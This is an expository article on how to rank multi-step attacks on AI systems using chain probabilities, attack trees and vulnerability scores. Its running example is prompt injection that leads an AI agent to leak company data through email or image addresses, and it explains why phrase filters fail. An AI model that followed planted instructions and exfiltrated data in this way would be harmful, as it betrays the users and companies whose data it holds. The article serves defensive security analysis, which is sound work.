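# Prioritizing multi-step attack scenarios against AI systems when the probabilities are unknown

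## What a multi-step attack scenario is and why it is hard to rank

A multi-step attack scenario is an account of how an attacker could cause harm by completing several steps, any of which may fail. Security teams have long written such accounts for computer networks, and researchers now also write them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A team can usually imagine more scenarios than it has people to work on, so it needs to rank them. Safety engineers commonly ask what would happen in each scenario, how likely it is and how bad the result would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. Likelihood is the first difficulty, because multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps nearly always gives a small number, even for attacks that happen often.

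Attacks on AI applications increasingly involve several steps. Many rely on prompt injection, in which a language model treats text supplied by an attacker as an instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides such attacks into seven stages, from getting the text in front of the model to the final theft or sabotage. It reviews thirty-six studies and incidents spanning about three years. The early attacks went through three of the stages, and recent ones through five.

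### The chain and its probability

In a conjunctive scenario, or chain, the harm occurs only if every step succeeds. Suppose an outsider wants to leak a company's data through its AI agent, a program in which a language model reads documents and operates tools such as email. The outsider has to plant text that the agent reads, get the agent to follow it, reach private data, get the data out and stay unnoticed. The probabilities below are invented.

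| Step | Probability, given that all earlier steps succeeded | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Plant text that the agent reads | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Have the agent follow it | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Reach private data | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Get the data out | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Stay unnoticed | 0.4 | 0.024 |

The whole chain succeeds in 2.4% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 600 get text in front of the agent, the agent follows that text in 240 of those, and after the remaining steps, 24 end in a leak that nobody notices.

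Researchers have demonstrated data leaks of this kind in real products. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists more than a dozen such products, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. According to Willison, the attack requires three things together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. In one case, a single connector for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three, since it could read public issues that anyone may file, access private repositories, and publish changes.

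The arithmetic in the table is the chain rule of probability:

P(all steps) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is a conditional step probability, the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. The product is the chain probability, the probability that a single attempt succeeds at every step. The rule holds for any chain, including one whose steps are related, provided that the factors are conditional.

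Analysts often instead multiply the probabilities of the steps considered separately. This product equals the chain probability when the steps are independent, meaning that success at earlier steps doesn't change the odds of later ones. Independence is doubtful in the data-leak example, because an agent already following the outsider's text will probably hand over private data more readily than one that receives the same request without having followed that text. If the request works one time in five on its own, an analyst who enters 0.2 for the third step instead of 0.5 gets a total of about 1%, less than half the correct figure. Touzet and colleagues list neglect of dependence between events among the weaknesses of published work on quantifying AI risk.

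A chain can never be more probable than its least probable step, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Adding a step can lower the chain's probability but never raise it. Removing "stay unnoticed" from the table, for example, changes the result from 2.4% to 6%. The 6% is the probability that data gets out at all, and the 2.4% is the probability that it gets out and nobody notices. Anyone who quotes a chain's probability therefore has to state exactly which harm the chain ends in. Some critics also argue that splitting a threat into many stages makes it look less likely than it is, an alleged error known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

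### When any one event is enough

In a disjunctive scenario, any one of several events is enough to cause the harm. Suppose the same five probabilities belonged to independent events, each of which would leak the data by itself. A leak would be avoided only if none of the events occurred, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3.6%. The probability of a leak would therefore be 96.4%, compared with 2.4% when all five events are required, even though the individual estimates are the same.

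Disputes about AI risk sometimes depend on this choice of structure. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two writers' models of the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity's survival. In Joseph Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, so its probability is at most that of the least likely condition. In Nate Soares's model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause it, so its probability is at least that of the most likely condition. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each separate event is and still reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

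The same entry points out that both models simplify, since real disasters tend to mix the two, with harm occurring if A and B both happen or if C does. Company data can leak through the five-step chain, or because someone steals an employee's password. Each of these is an attack path, a set of steps sufficient to reach the attacker's goal. If the password theft has a 10% chance of success and is independent of the chain, the probability that at least one of the two works is about 12%, and most of that comes from the password theft, which the five-step list leaves out. Attack trees, a standard diagram in security work, show such combinations with AND and OR gates.

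A single documented attack chain may represent several different chains in practice. Brodt and colleagues describe seven stages but note that attackers may skip some, merge others or run them at the same time.

### Two maxims that pull apart

Security people have two sayings about who holds the advantage, and they seem to contradict each other.

The first favours the defender. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied the military term "kill chain" to network intrusions. They divided an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (pairing malicious code with a file that will carry it), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The intruder must complete all seven, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain". Their example is a campaign of three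 attempts. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruders reused that exploit with a new delivery method, which got past the earlier defences. By June the defenders had protections at most stages. At least one mitigation was in place each time, and all three attempts failed. The paper concludes from this model that such attackers have no inherent advantage.

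The second saying favours the attacker. Its usual wording, given in a University of Texas lecture, *Why Security is Hard*, is that the defender has to eliminate every exploitable vulnerability, while the attacker "only needs to find one". Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, gives the example of a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. Anderson says a defender with ten million hours finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug, but the stated rates give 10,000 bugs and 1%, which is worse for the defender.

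Each maxim is true of a different structure. The kill chain is a conjunction, so stopping any one step stops the attack. Anderson's bugs form a disjunction, in which each bug is a separate way in and closing one leaves the rest open. In the data-leak example, if the company removes every way for the agent to send data out, the fourth factor falls to zero, and so does the probability of the whole chain. If the outsider instead has ten independent paths, each with a 2.4% chance of working, and tries them all, the probability that at least one works is 21.6%. Blocking one path completely lowers that only to 19.6%.

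Some practitioners reject the second maxim. Gaynor (2018), in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that layered defences turn single flaws into chains. A sandbox, which confines a program to a small part of the machine, forces the attacker to find another vulnerability before reaching anything valuable, and monitoring forces the attacker to avoid mistakes throughout. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argues similarly that although an intruder needs only one victim to get in, a defender needs only one trace of the intruder to start responding. Bejtlich adds that this depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which is often outside its control. Both arguments are compatible with Anderson's arithmetic because they rely on defences that a system may not have. Without the sandbox or the monitoring, a single flaw can still be enough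 to let an attacker in.

The two structures can also occur inside one another, since each step in a chain may have many ways through it. This qualifies the first maxim, because although breaking one step is enough, some steps are much easier to break than others. Vendors fixed most of the leaks on Willison's list by closing the channel through which data left, which is the kill-chain approach at its best. But users who connect their own tools to an agent reopen that step, because a web request, an image that loads from an outside server or a link that someone clicks can all carry data out. The step at which the agent follows the planted text is even harder to close. David C (2025) explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, since it only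 predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. A filter that blocks known malicious phrases fails because an attacker can reword the attack in endless ways. David C advises using ordinary software to limit what the agent can do, and watching for failed attempts, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine the text.

### Why the estimates are worse for AI

This arithmetic needs a probability for each step, and good estimates are scarce for AI systems. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities in it. The definition also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. In the data-leak example, analysts might doubt whether 0.4 is the right probability for the second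 step, or whether the model has the right five steps.

Multi-step attack scenarios are hard to rank partly because there are few past cases. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicines. A regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver knows what liver damage looks like and can test for it in many patients, so the remaining question is how often the drug causes it. With the most advanced AI systems, some possible harms have never happened and others have not even been imagined, so the list of events that need probabilities is incomplete. This matters more for a ranking of chains than an error in any single probability, because the total leaves out any attack path that nobody has thought of.

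The other reason is that AI capabilities change quickly, so a step probability that rests on what models can do may be out of date by the next quarterly review. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the record on its software tasks was about five hours, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released two and a half months after the record holder then reached about twelve hours. By early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative, though she warned that the new measurement was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant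 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were quickly gaining the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

Errors in the step estimates also compound. If the true probabilities of the second, third and fourth steps in the data-leak example are each one and a half times the estimates, the chain probability is 8.1%. If the estimates are each too high by the same factor, it is 0.7%. These fairly modest errors produce an elevenfold range, which is wide enough to move the scenario from the top of a list to the bottom.

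Estimating one risk factor precisely may not help much in ranking a scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine models of AI-assisted attack at three levels of AI capability. In almost all of them, the spread of the risk estimates widened as the assumed capability rose. The models' four risk factors contributed about equally to that spread, so knowing any one of them would have left most of the uncertainty.

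The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A security team faces a small version of this dilemma whenever multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives a figure as low as 2.4%. Setting the data-leak scenario aside would be justified if the outsider had one attempt and no other path, the five estimates were sound, and the company could absorb the loss. The justification is weaker if the attacker can try again or take a second path, or if several steps share a common cause. If nobody can determine the probabilities, the team needs a decision rule that does not depend on them.

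## Attack trees and how they combine steps

An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones, until it reaches actions simple enough to estimate one at a time. The goal is the root and the actions are the leaves. An AND gate joins subgoals that the attacker must all achieve, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. The simplest attack tree is a chain, which has a single AND gate. A tree that also has OR gates contains several chains, so an analyst can compare them on one diagram.

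### From fault trees to attack trees

Attack trees developed from fault trees, which engineers drew to analyze accidents. The root of a fault tree is a failure of the whole system, and the leaves are the smaller failures that could lead to it. *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels* (Kordy and Wideł, 2018) dates fault trees to the 1960s. According to *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks* (Lenin, 2015), Weiss adapted the method to information systems in 1991 under the name "threat logic trees". *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) then brought it to a wide audience under its present name.

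Schneier's main example is a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation. One way to learn the combination is eavesdropping, which has an AND gate because the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say the numbers aloud. Schneier gives each leaf an invented cost, and the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If a pay rise increased the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would be to threaten that person, at $60,000, so a defence against one attack raises the thief's minimum cost only to that of the next-cheapest attack.

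Schneier used the same reasoning to dismiss a common worry about the email encryption program PGP. Users argued over whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but the attack tree contained much easier ways to read someone's mail, such as recording the victim's keystrokes.

### Calculating from the leaves to the root

Suppose the outsider who wants to leak a company's data through its AI agent now has two ways to get the data out instead of one. The agent can send an email, or it can display an image whose web address contains the data, so that loading the image sends the data to the outsider's server. Each leaf in the tree below has two invented numbers: the probability that the step succeeds if the earlier steps did, and the hours of work it takes the outsider.

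- Leak the data without anyone noticing (AND)
  - Plant text that the agent reads: 0.6, 2 hours
  - Have the agent follow it: 0.4, 20 hours
  - Reach private data: 0.5, 3 hours
  - Get the data out (OR)
    - By email: 0.5, 1 hour
    - Through an image address: 0.3, 4 hours
  - Stay unnoticed: 0.4, 10 hours

The analyst works upwards, replacing each gate with a single number. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its branches, as in any chain. For an OR gate with independent branches, the rule is:

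p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The OR gate's probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.65. The AND gate then multiplies 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.4, which gives 3.1%, compared with 2.4% when email was the only way out.

To calculate the effort an attack requires, an AND gate adds the hours of its branches and an OR gate takes the branch with the fewest hours. Email takes one hour and the image takes four, so the whole attack takes 36 hours. If the company blocks outgoing email, the total rises by only three hours, to 39, while the probability falls to 1.4%.

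These two results describe different attackers. The 3.1% is the chance of success for an outsider who prepares both channels and tries the second if the first fails, which takes 40 hours. The 36 hours is the time spent by an outsider who uses only email. An outsider who picks the single best channel has a 2.4% chance, because the OR gate then takes the larger of its two probabilities, 0.5. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga) treats the probability of the likeliest attack and the total probability that some attack succeeds as separate measures. A tree's "probability" is ambiguous unless the report specifies which measure it uses, and the gap between the two widens as the tree gains alternatives.

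Trying every option can lower the attacker's chance of success. If using two channels cut the chance of the leak staying unnoticed from 0.4 to 0.3, the outsider's overall chance of success would be 2.3%, slightly lower than with email alone.

### When two drawings give two answers

Analysts can draw the same attacks in more than one way. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines a tree's meaning as the set of attacks it contains, regardless of its shape, where each attack is a collection of leaves. The data-leak tree contains two attacks, one with email and one with the image. An analyst could redraw it as an OR gate over two complete five-step chains without changing its meaning.

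A sound calculation should therefore give the same answer for both drawings. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that the bottom-up method does so if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition. The rules for combining hours satisfy this condition. The four common steps take 35 hours, and 35 plus the smaller of 1 and 4 equals the smaller of 36 and 39. Taking the best single probability also satisfies the condition.

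In the second drawing, the OR rule gives the wrong "tries everything" probability. It combines the email chain's 2.4% and the image chain's 1.44% into 3.8%, but the right answer is still 3.1%. The calculation treats the four shared steps as independent in each chain, which would be true only if the outsider planted a new text, with a new chance of success, for each channel.

Mauw and Oostdijk give another case that fails, the cost of defending against every attack in a tree. Suppose it costs $30,000 to stop the agent from following planted text, $20,000 to close each channel, and more than $30,000 to block any other step. In the first drawing, the defender compares $30,000 with $40,000 for closing both channels and correctly chooses the $30,000 defence. In the second, the calculation takes the cheapest defence for each chain separately and adds them up to $40,000, even though the $30,000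 defence would stop both chains.

### When one step appears in several branches

The bottom-up method goes wrong on the second drawing because a step is repeated. The method evaluates each branch separately, so it treats a step that appears in two branches as two different steps. Kordy and Wideł illustrate this with a tree for stealing money from a bank account. The thief can steal the victim's card and PIN and use a cash machine, or log in to the victim's online bank. Logging in takes a user name and a password, and a single phishing message can obtain both, so "phishing" appears twice in the tree.

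| Route, with the bank's and the victim's defences in place | Bottom-up cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machine, with a hidden camera to film the PIN | 165 | 165 |
| Online bank, with phishing and a stolen phone | 210 | 140 |

The bottom-up method counts the thief's phishing cost of 70 twice. This makes the cash machine look like the cheapest target, so a bank that relied on the method would protect the wrong route.

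With probabilities, the quick method can underestimate or overestimate an attack's likelihood. If two branches under an AND gate share a step that succeeds half the time, the method multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and makes the attack look half as likely as it is. Under an OR gate, as in the redrawn data-leak tree, a repeated step makes the attack look more likely than it is.

Correcting the error requires knowing whether two leaves with the same label stand for one action or two. Bossuat and Kordy (2017) illustrate this in *Evil Twins* with a student who copies both the questions and the solutions of an exam from a teacher's laptop. Each branch includes 45 minutes for getting access to the laptop, and the bottom-up total is three and a half hours. That total is right if the student has to come back another day for the second file, but 45 minutes too long if one visit is enough for both. The labels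 don't show which case applies, so Bossuat and Kordy propose a way to mark which repeated leaves are the same action.

Even when the meaning is clear, the exact calculation can be slow. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every such tree. Their method converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a compact map of which combinations of steps succeed. In the worst case the diagram grows exponentially with the number of steps, but in practice it is often small. Some measures avoid the problem, such as the minimum skill an attacker needs. An attack requires as much skill as its hardest step, and counting a step twice doesn't change that maximum.

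### What the attacker does after a failed step

A probability or a cost on its own doesn't show whether anyone would bother with the attack. Researchers in Estonia developed a series of models that combine the two. In the first, as Lenin recounts, Buldas and colleagues (2006) gave each leaf a cost, a probability of success and two expected penalties, one for an attempt that succeeds and one for an attempt that fails. Each expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment. The attacker's expected profit is:

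Outcome = −Cost + p × (Gains − penalty after success) − (1 − p) × penalty after failure

A rational attacker chooses the most profitable attack, or doesn't attack if none would make a profit. The defender aims to reduce the attacker's profit from every attack to zero or below.

The later models differ mainly in what they let the attacker do when a step fails. Jürgenson and Willemson's *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* shows why this matters with an example in which the attacker needs step C and either A or B to reach a goal worth 10,000. Each step has an 80% chance of success. Attempting a step costs 100 plus an expected penalty of 1,000, whether it succeeds or fails, for a total of 1,100.

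Under the 2006 rules, the attacker picks one branch at an OR gate and never prepares a backup. A and C together succeed 64% of the time, which brings in 6,400 on average. They cost 2,200, so the expected profit is 4,200.

In the parallel model of Jürgenson and Willemson, the attacker may launch A, B and C together. The chance of success rises to 76.8% and the cost rises to 3,300, which leaves a profit of 4,380. The attacker still can't react to a failure, and pays for A and B even when C fails and the attack can't succeed.

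In Jürgenson and Willemson's *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, the attacker tries the steps in an order fixed in advance, skips any step that can no longer affect the result, and stops when the result is certain. In the three-step example, the best plan starts with C, because the attack can't succeed without it. The attacker tries A only if C succeeds, and B only if A then fails. The chance of success is still 76.8%, but the average cost falls to 2,156 and the profit rises to 5,524. Starting with A would give a profit of 5,304.

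In the fully adaptive model, which Lenin also attributes to Buldas and colleagues, the attacker follows no fixed order and either chooses the next step based on everything that has happened so far or gives up. This flexibility adds nothing in the three-step example, because each result leaves only one sensible choice. It helps in larger trees, where a failure on one branch may make a step on another branch the better choice.

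The infinite-repetition model removes another restriction by letting the attacker retry a step as many times as needed. If failure has no consequence beyond the cost of the attempt, a step that works 80% of the time takes 1.25 attempts on average and always succeeds eventually. The table shows how much the result changes, assuming that a penalty is a fine that doesn't end the attack.

| Model | After a failed step, the attacker can | Chance of success | Expected profit |
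|---|---|---|---|
| Buldas and colleagues (2006) | do nothing | 64% | 4,200 |
| Parallel | do nothing, but a backup is already under way | 76.8% | 4,380 |
| Serial | go on to the next useful step in a fixed order | 76.8% | 5,524 |
| Fully adaptive | choose any untried step, or give up | 76.8% | 5,524 |
| Infinite repetition | try the same step again | 100% | 7,250 |

The choice of model can change whether a system appears safe. If the goal were worth only 3,000, the best attack would lose 280 under both the 2006 rules and the parallel model, and the defender would conclude that no rational attacker would try. Under the serial model, the same attack would earn 148, or 250 with repetition.

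Retrying helps an attacker less when a failed attempt can expose them. In the original adaptive and repetition models, getting caught ends the attack. If p is the probability that one attempt succeeds and q the probability that it fails without the attacker getting caught, the chance of eventually succeeding is p / (1 − q). In the data-leak example, the agent follows the planted text 40% of the time. Suppose that another 50% of attempts fail unnoticed and 10% alert the company. An outsider who keeps trying then succeeds at this step 80% of the time, which raises the chance for the email-only chain from 2.4% to 4.8%. If every failure alerted the company, the outsider would gain nothing by retrying. Detecting failed attempts therefore lowers the overall chance of success even if it makes no single attempt harder.

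Lenin objects that the ending is unrealistic too, because a detected attacker may carry on, and proposes a model that allows this. The thesis argues more broadly that it is safer to overestimate the attacker than to underestimate them. A model that limits the attacker too much can make an unsafe system look safe. It may also be harder to compute, since the serial model has to compare every useful set of steps in every order, and ten steps alone have about 3.6 million orders. Giving the attacker more freedom than any real one has simplifies the calculation, and if even this attacker can't make a profit, a weaker one can't either. However, this approach causes false alarms. Its guarantee also covers only attackers who want money, and it depends on a complete tree and on leaf estimates that aren't biased in the defender's favor.

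### Adding the defender to the tree

An ordinary attack tree shows only the attacker's side. *Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) adds nodes for the defender's countermeasures, which the attacker can counter in turn. In the paper's example, a company protects its data with passwords. Attackers guess passwords from a dictionary, so the company demands stronger ones. Employees then write these on sticky notes or reuse them on weaker systems, which gives attackers another way to get them.

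In the calculation, an attack step that has a defence against it works only if the defence is absent or the attacker defeats it. In Kordy and Wideł's bank tree, the cheapest attack without defences is to phish for both credentials and log in, which costs 80. If the bank also sends a code by text message, the thief has to steal the victim's phone, which costs another 60 and brings the total to the 140 in the table above. The tree shows how much the defence adds to the attacker's costs and which step the attacker would take to get around it. The text message makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out, like Schneier's pay rise for the person who knows the combination.

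### Attack trees for AI systems

Researchers have begun to draw attack trees for systems built on large language models. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) studies a design for a healthcare assistant that reads patient records and calls outside tools, with one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records, and making the service unavailable. The trees combine ordinary break-ins, attacks on the model, and prompt injection, since an attacker may need one to carry out another. The trees also show shared weaknesses. For example, indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of a medical knowledge base both depend on the assistant accepting outside content without checking it.

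For each risk, Nagaraja and Bahsi find the most plausible path, rate its likelihood from 1 to 5, and multiply that by an impact rating from 1 to 5. This treats an OR gate as a choice of the best path, so a risk with ten plausible paths scores no higher than a risk with one. The ratings are also only rough ranks. A trivial exploit that affects a few non-critical patients (5 × 2) and an unlikely attack that could kill (2 × 5) both score 10, although a hospital would probably not treat them alike.

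In a companion study, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) use attack–defence trees to analyse the same assistant. They add an ordered AND gate, because an attacker has to gain a foothold before using it. In their simplest tree, the attacker first gets control of what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then injects a prompt. A defence makes a step harder but doesn't remove it from the tree. They find that the three kinds of threat often converge on a few dominant paths through shared points, where one control can weaken several attacks. These shared points are the repeated steps that make the bottom-up calculation inaccurate, so it is least reliable where a defence is most useful.

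Other work uses attack graphs, which software can generate from a description of a system and its known weaknesses. *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL, a tool that generates these graphs, to applications in which several AI agents work together, and tests it on two such applications. It also starts a database of language-model vulnerabilities for the tool to use.

### What a tree leaves out

An attack tree contains only the paths that its builders thought of. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to extend, perhaps several times over some months, and admits that there is always a chance that an attack was forgotten. Leaving out an alternative under an OR gate, such as the theft of an employee's password in the data-leak example, makes the total too low, while leaving out a step under an AND gate makes it too high. For example, Bossuat and Kordy describe a tree in which a student gets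 into a teacher's computer by obtaining a user name and a password, with no leaf for reaching the machine.

An attacker may complete every listed step and still not achieve the goal. Mantel and Probst (2019), in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, observe that the formal definitions describe the attacker's actions but don't connect them satisfactorily to the goal at the root. Success may also depend on how the system and other people behave, and on whether the result has to last. For example, an outsider who gets the agent to send an email has achieved little if the company's mail server holds it for review.

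The numbers at the leaves are usually the weakest part. Schneier expected them to come from painstaking research on the system, and warned that they would change as attacks became easier. Jürgenson and Willemson say only that the analyst must evaluate the elementary attacks "somehow", and they tested the speed of their method on 500 trees with random values. Nagaraja and Bahsi based their likelihood ratings for the healthcare assistant on judgement, informed by earlier literature and real deployments. Careful calculation at the gates can't make up for poor estimates at the leaves, but a tree does show which estimates would change the result. In the data-leak example, the chance that the agent follows the planted text affects both attacks, while the chance that an image gets the data out affects only one.

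## How vulnerability scores treat chains of weaknesses

An attack tree needs a number at every leaf, and for ordinary software flaws many numbers are already public. Each known vulnerability gets an identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, and various organisations publish scores for these vulnerabilities. Some scores rate how severe a vulnerability is, and others estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it. Teams use both to decide what to fix first, but neither is a conditional step probability, and the scoring schemes mostly rate one vulnerability at a time.

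### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. An analyst fills in a set of base metrics, which determine the base score. Some describe exploitability, such as whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what kind of account the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. The rest describe the impact on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide*, written by FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, says that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

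Exploitability describes the conditions an attack needs, not how likely the attack is. A flaw that anyone on the internet could exploit may never interest an attacker. FIRST says that adjusting the base score with information about existing exploits and the analyst's own network brings it much closer to risk. Vendors and public databases usually publish scores without these adjustments.

A score on FIRST's version 4.0 scale is a position in a ranking of expert opinion, so 8.5 doesn't mean an 85% chance, and multiplying two scores has no meaning. The scale's metrics can combine in about 15 million ways. FIRST's working group sorted these combinations into 270 sets and asked experts to judge which of two sets was more severe. It then ranked the sets with Elo, the method that ranks chess players from their game results, and fitted the ranking to the 101 values from 0.0 to 10.0.

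The scoring rules also limit which later steps of an attack an analyst may count. In the guide to version 3.1, FIRST (2019) gives the example of a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a crafted request. The analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can use the password anywhere, so the analyst counts only the loss of confidentiality, and the flaw scores 7.5. If the analyst knew of a login page where the password gave the attacker full control, the same flaw would score 9.8.

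An organisation that uses scores as a cutoff can overlook a flaw that completes a serious attack chain. For example, the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. A flaw that scores 3.9 passes, whatever an attacker could combine it with.

### Scoring two flaws together

CVSS has no formal metric for chains, but FIRST lets analysts publish a combined score alongside each flaw's own score. The combined score uses the least restrictive exploitability metrics and the most serious impact metrics from the flaws in the chain.

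Both versions of the guide use the same example of two flaws. The local flaw lets an attacker who already has an ordinary account on a machine seriously damage its confidentiality, integrity and availability. The remote flaw lets an outsider with no account run code on the machine if a user there does something to complete the attack, but the damage is slight. An outsider can exploit the remote flaw to gain access as a local user, and then exploit the local flaw.

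FIRST gives the local flaw's metrics a score of 7.8 under version 3.1. It gives no score for the remote flaw or the chain, but both can be calculated with the version 3.1 formula. For flaws like these, the formula adds an exploitability value to an impact value and rounds up to the next tenth.

| | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local flaw | 1.835 | 5.873 | 7.8 |
| Remote flaw | 2.835 | 3.373 | 6.3 |
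| Remote flaw, then local flaw | 2.835 | 5.873 | 8.8 |

The chain scores higher than either flaw, but it is less likely to succeed than either one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remote flaw works in 30% of attempts and the local flaw then works in 80% of the cases that get that far. The chain succeeds in 24% of attempts.

Both results are right because they measure different things. The score rates what an attacker could do with the flaws. An outsider can't exploit the local flaw on its own and can do little damage with the remote flaw, but the two together let an outsider do serious damage. The probability measures how often an attempt succeeds at every step.

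A company can combine likelihood and damage by calculating its average loss per attempt. Suppose slight damage costs $10,000 and serious damage costs $100,000. With only the remote flaw present, 30% of outsiders' attempts succeed, so the average loss is $3,000. With both flaws present, 6% of attempts stop after the first step and 24% complete the chain, so the average loss is $24,600. The full chain is less likely to succeed than its first step, but adding the second flaw makes the average loss about eight times as large.

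Analysts can overstate a chain's score if they apply the chaining rule by picking the least restrictive value of each metric separately. In FIRST's example, the remote flaw requires a user to act but the local flaw doesn't, so this method would drop the requirement and score the chain 9.8. FIRST keeps the requirement because the outsider can't start the attack unless a user acts.

The rule also ignores how hard the later steps are. If the local flaw required a complex attack, its own score would fall from 7.8 to 7.0, but the chain would still score 8.8. A chain of five flaws scores the same as a chain of two if both start with the same kind of access and end in the same damage. In the first section's example, an AI agent leaks company data. An analyst who considered this a simple attack that needs no account and no help from a user would enter the same metrics as for the web server that reveals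 a password. The score would be 7.5 whether the chain probability was 2.4% or 24%. A chained score can help a team decide which chains would do the most damage, but the team needs other evidence of how often they would succeed.

### EPSS and the chance of exploitation

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that exploitation of each CVE entry will be observed within the next 30 days. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why companies want such estimates. It cites research in which companies fixed about 16% of their vulnerabilities per month, while attackers had exploited only about 5% of all vulnerabilities. Fixing 16% would be enough if it included the exploited 5%, but companies can't tell whether it does.

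EPSS is a machine-learning model trained on data from a few security companies that monitor their customers' networks. Its scores depend on both how many attackers try a flaw and how often they succeed. A flaw that works every time could therefore score close to zero because nobody tries to exploit it, so an EPSS score can't substitute for a conditional step probability.

Multiplying EPSS scores doesn't give the probability of a chain either. If two flaws each score 0.1 and are independent, their product, 0.01, is the chance that someone observes attacks on both within the same 30 days. Those attacks might be unrelated and hit different companies. Flaws that attackers use together are also the least likely to be independent, since an attacker who has a use for one has a reason to exploit the other.

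EPSS scores are known to be too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. The model's designers leave past exploitation out of its inputs, because including it made the model worse at prediction. Mell and Spring use the history of a flaw's scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation, which they call LEV, for "likely exploited vulnerabilities":

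LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the flaw's EPSS score at the start of a 30-day window, with the last score scaled down if its window is shorter. The derivation uses the chain rule to find the probability that no exploitation occurs, so each factor is the probability of no exploitation in one window, given none in the earlier ones. EPSS scores suit this calculation because they are already calculated as if nobody had observed any exploitation. The formula gives a lower bound because past exploitation makes further exploitation more likely than the scores indicate.

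Mell and Spring examine a flaw in SupportCandy, a plugin for the website software WordPress. Over twenty windows, the flaw's EPSS score never rose above 0.16 and was around 0.05 for most of that time. Its LEV was 0.70, meaning that exploitation at some point was more likely than not, but an organisation that looked only at each month's score would have seen a minor risk throughout.

The formula matches the rule for an OR gate in an attack tree. It treats each window as another chance for attackers to exploit one flaw. A chain needs an AND gate across several flaws, and the formula has no term for that. It would be a mistake to use the 0.70 in a chain as the probability that an attack on SupportCandy works.

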